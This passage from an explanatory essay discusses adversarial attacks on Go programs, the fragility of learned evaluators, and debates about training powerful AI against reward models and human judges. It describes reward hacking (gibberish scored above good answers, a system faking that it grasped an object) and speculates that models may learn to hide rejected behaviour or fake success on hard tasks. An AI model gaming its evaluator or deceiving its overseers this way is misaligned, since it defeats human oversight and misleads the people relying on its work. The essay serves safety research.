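| After nine rounds | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
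| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked against attacks that the programs had been trained against. The original adversary never beat the retrained KataGo, and in the nine-round experiment each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the previous attacker. But the defenders kept losing to new versions of the ring attack, which people find no harder to handle than the old ones. The new attacker that won 81% of games needed less than 5% of the computing used for the defender, although it rarely won when the defender searched more deeply.

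### What Go implies about dimension

Each of the 361 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, so there are about 10¹⁷² possible arrangements. Recording one takes about 570 bits, compared with about 24,600 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. The smallest change to a board changes a whole stone, so an attacker can't spread a faint change over thousands of coordinates.

The concentration theorems also give only a weak guarantee for a board this small. Suppose the points were independent and random, and a program misjudged 1% of arrangements. The bound for independent symbols would then guarantee only that 99% of arrangements could be turned into misjudged ones by changing up to 58 points, about a sixth of the board. Real positions are not random, and an attacker can't rearrange them freely, because the opponent places about half the stones.

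The number of possible positions still matters, because when there are too many, a program can't learn the right answer for each one separately. Noughts and crosses has at most 19,683 arrangements, and a computer can work out perfect play for all of them. Go has far too many positions for that, so a program has to generalize from the ones it has seen, and it may generalize badly.

The ring failures seem to come from one missing concept that amateurs learn easily. The vision transformer misjudged ring positions even on 11 by 11 boards, which have about a third as many coordinates as a standard board. This is only weak evidence against a role for dimension, since it doesn't show how the attacker's win rate changes with board size. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, because a program that trains only against copies of itself may never explore the positions that would correct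 its mistake. The text judges that accepted a lone colon as an answer probably had a similar gap in their training.

KataGo also shows that optimizing against a learned evaluator can improve results. Without search, it plays about as well as a top-100 European player, but searching for moves that lead to highly rated positions makes it superhuman. Training corrects the evaluator using the outcomes of KataGo's own games, and because the rules determine who won, the developer can generate as many correct labels as compute allows. The remaining errors were in positions that self-play had rarely reached, and an adversary with a different aim later steered games toward them.

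### Faces and human values

Some researchers worry about a much more ambitious evaluator, which would score plans or entire future states of the world by how good they are for people. There is no experiment on such an evaluator to compare with the Go results, so the debate relies on analogies, and one of the best known is about faces.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists gaps in the argument that advanced AI threatens human survival. One step of that argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. If we left boredom out of a description of human values, for example, the best future by that description might be one perfect moment repeated forever.

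Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look human. Yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might forget it, just as someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. A model that learns from examples should instead make small errors, which shrink as it gets more data. People's values also differ from one another, so a model might not need to match anyone's exactly.

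The success of image generators is good evidence that models can learn a rich concept from inputs with many coordinates, so high ambient dimension alone doesn't prevent a model from learning human values. But this evidence is about typical outputs, and an evaluator also has to be right about unusual ones.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this objection. He wanted to see whether the image that a model rates as *most* face-like would look human. Some commenters answered that modern generators draw samples that resemble their training data rather than searching for the highest-rated image, and that one popular type returns a normal face when asked for the most probable one. Others replied that a planner needs the best output, not the most probable one. Someone who wants an excellent essay, for example, has to be able to recognize the best one, because the most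 probable essay might be a single word.

This part of the dispute is about maximization and would arise in a space of any dimension. An error rate that would hardly matter in a generator can ruin a planner that searches for the highest score. Suppose an evaluator wrongly gives its top score to one plan in a million. If we pick a plan at random, the chance of getting a bad one for this reason is one in a million. If we generate a million plans and keep the highest-scoring one, the chance is about 63%, assuming that no good plan scores as high. With ten million plans, it is over 99.99%.

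Maximizing an adversarially trained classifier's score produced recognizable objects, which partly answers Soares's challenge. But the search stayed within a limited distance of its starting images, so it did not look for the highest-scoring image among all possible images.

### Planning without full maximization

A planner could also work more like an image generator, with one model proposing realistic plans and an evaluator steering it toward the better ones. A critic in the discussion objected that this protects against errors only by keeping plans close to typical ones, while the best plan for a new problem may be very unusual. The critic predicted that a generator trained on every kind of photograph except faces could not be steered into producing good faces, which would be worth testing. A supporter of this kind of planner acknowledged that giving the evaluator more influence produces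 plans that score higher but are less realistic, much as weakening a KL penalty does for text.

People also disagree about whether a planner would look for its own evaluator's errors. Some argue that any search for the highest score is in effect an attack on the evaluator, whatever the agent intends. Others argue that a sensible agent builds its plans from strategies that have worked before. An agent that wants diamonds has good reason to study geology, but no obvious reason to look for fake diamonds that would fool its own judgement. It might also know that its judgement is unreliable in strange cases, and avoid them.

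The second view is plausible for an agent that can choose how it plans, but it is less reassuring about training. Reinforcement learning has produced gibberish that a top-ranked reward model scored above good answers. This happened because the training algorithm reinforced whatever scored well, and it did not require any part of the system to intend to fool the reward model.

Several commenters made the separate point that an AI system could understand human values very well and still not act on them. The analogy with faces doesn't help settle this, because it concerns only what a model can learn.

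### Training against learned helpers

FAR.AI, a research organization that took part in both Go studies, draws a broader conclusion in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most proposals for making a powerful AI system safe use other learned models to train or check it. If these helpers have errors that the main system can exploit, the proposals may fail. FAR.AI rates the risk by how *able* the main system is to fool the helper and how strong its *incentive* is:

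- Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model carries a high risk, because training directly rewards the main system for fooling the helper.
- Imitating human examples carries a low to medium risk. The main system gains nothing from a high score, but its abilities also level off at around human level.
- Using the helper only to inspect the finished system carries a low to medium risk too. The risk grows if developers respond to a failed inspection by adjusting the training and trying again, since this selects for systems that pass.

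These ratings are the organization's own judgement. In 2023 it gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transformed the world, 45% that they would solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never would. It counts the problem as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if many smaller errors remain. It is most enthusiastic about methods that would still work if the helpers had errors.

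One critic answered that a reward model only has to be right about the texts that the current language model is likely to write, not about every possible text. If training begins to exploit an error, people will label the resulting answers as bad and update the reward model. Each update makes a little more optimization safe. On this view, the reward model's errors only increase the number of human labels required, so the dispute is about sample efficiency. The critic added that labelling costs seemed manageable and that larger models needed fewer labels.

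A defender of FAR.AI's position largely accepted this for ordinary training with human feedback, but argued that it could require an enormous number of extra labels. Suppose that answers vary in 30 yes-or-no features, and the reward model can be wrong about any combination of them. If each label corrects only one combination, fixing them all could take about a billion labels. If each label instead teaches the model how to treat one feature in general, 30 might be enough. In this example, the number of dimensions matters a great deal, but only if the reward model generalizes badly from its corrections.

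The nine rounds of Go training are the closest measured case, and they give each side some support. Defenders learned to beat known attacks with relatively little computing, while the attackers used 18 times as much over the whole experiment. But corrections didn't carry over well to new versions of the same attack, and the ninth defender still lost often. The experiment was also harsher than the critic's proposal, because most attackers trained until they could reliably beat the current defender. Developers can instead stop optimizing early and collect new labels before an exploit dominates.

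The two sides disagreed about what happens if labels arrive too late. The critic thought the usual result would be a less useful model, which developers would have a commercial reason to fix. The defender worried that rewarding bad behaviour even briefly might strengthen a part of the model that works against its users, and that later training might teach this part to hide instead of removing it. As a precaution, the defender suggested returning the language model to its last approved version after each update of the reward model and repeating the training, so that the final model would never have been rewarded for the behaviour that people rejected. This would probably require many more labels.

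Some methods train a language model directly on human comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit. These methods still need people to judge reliably. If a task is too complex for people to judge, more rounds of feedback won't correct the errors that people miss.

### Whether better training can remove the errors

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes its title from a disagreement in 2018. Yudkowsky expected neural networks to keep "weird squiggles", meaning inputs that look ordinary but get the wrong label. He doubted that any achievable amount of computing would remove them all. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thought that getting every small perturbation right takes a larger model and more data than getting most of them right, but that adversarial training would probably succeed with enough of both. In 2024, Davis cautiously leaned toward Christiano's view.

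Later results for CIFAR-10 photographs are compatible with parts of both views. More data and computing made networks much more robust, as Christiano expected, but Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human robustness would take vastly more computing. These results also cover only small perturbations, whereas a powerful planner might choose something very unlike the training examples.

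One commenter on Davis's essay explained why that difference matters. Adversarial training needs a rule for which changes an attacker may make, and a correct label for each changed input. Image researchers need almost no new labelling, because they assume that a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. If the "attacker" is a system that can reshape the world, there is no obvious limit on the changes, and a truly new situation has no similar example from which to take the label. People would have to judge it, and their judgement may also have exploitable errors.

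Another commenter doubted that robust evaluators are possible in many practical tasks, because a tiny change to something like a business plan can sometimes change the outcome completely. Davis replied that each plan would still have a definite profitability, and that a model's failure to learn it is a limitation of the model. Both points can be true, but if small details matter that much, an evaluator has to react strongly to some small changes and ignore others, and assuming that similar plans have similar value is not enough to label them correctly.

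### People as judges

Small changes to an image can also change what people see. Davis describes an experiment in which Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo used adversarially trained networks to design perturbations of photographs, then showed the altered photographs to people for up to 0.8 seconds. The perturbations that changed the networks' answers also changed people's answers, while random perturbations of the same size had no effect on people. Davis gives the size of the perturbations but not the share of answers that changed.

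The perturbations had a total distance of up to 30, on images of 224 by 224 pixels. Two ordinary ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so people's judgements can change at less than a quarter of that distance. But a perturbation of 30 changes a typical colour value by about 20 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, and is about five times as large as the largest total distance that the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 allows. This experiment therefore doesn't show that people are as fragile as ordinary networks, because much smaller changes can fool those networks.

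The experiment may not show human errors. If the aim is to predict what people see in a picture, and they now see a dog, "dog" is the right answer. Researchers usually define the true value in image recognition this way, which is why adversarially trained networks can be useful for designing such pictures, since they respond to some of the same patterns as people do.

That definition doesn't work for plans and world states, because a situation can look good to everyone who inspects it and still be bad. FAR.AI mentions a training process that fooled human evaluators by learning to make it look as though it had grasped an object. FAR.AI also points to cults whose members have given up their possessions, their freedom and sometimes their lives. These cases show that people can be misled, but not how easily an AI system could mislead a careful group of judges with time and good tools.

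In the discussion about faces, one commenter objected that people can recognize faces perfectly, but not good futures. Another replied that people make mistakes with faces too, though they judge faces much better than futures and agree about them far more, but was unsure whether this difference affects the argument. To judge a plan, people must also predict its consequences. One commenter argued that if we give an AI system a very difficult task, faking success needs to be at least as hard as succeeding, or the system may learn to fake it.

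Dimension could matter here for reasons largely unrelated to adversarial perturbations. Suppose a plan can improve 1,000 equally important features of a city, but the judges can observe only ten. If the sum of the squared improvements is limited, a planner that maximizes the judges' score will improve only those ten, and achieve 10% of the best possible total improvement. If there were 100,000 features and the judges still observed ten, it would achieve 1%. If improving the visible features also damages the hidden ones, the city could end up worse off. Training a model to copy the judges perfectly would not help, because the judges themselves can't observe the hidden features.
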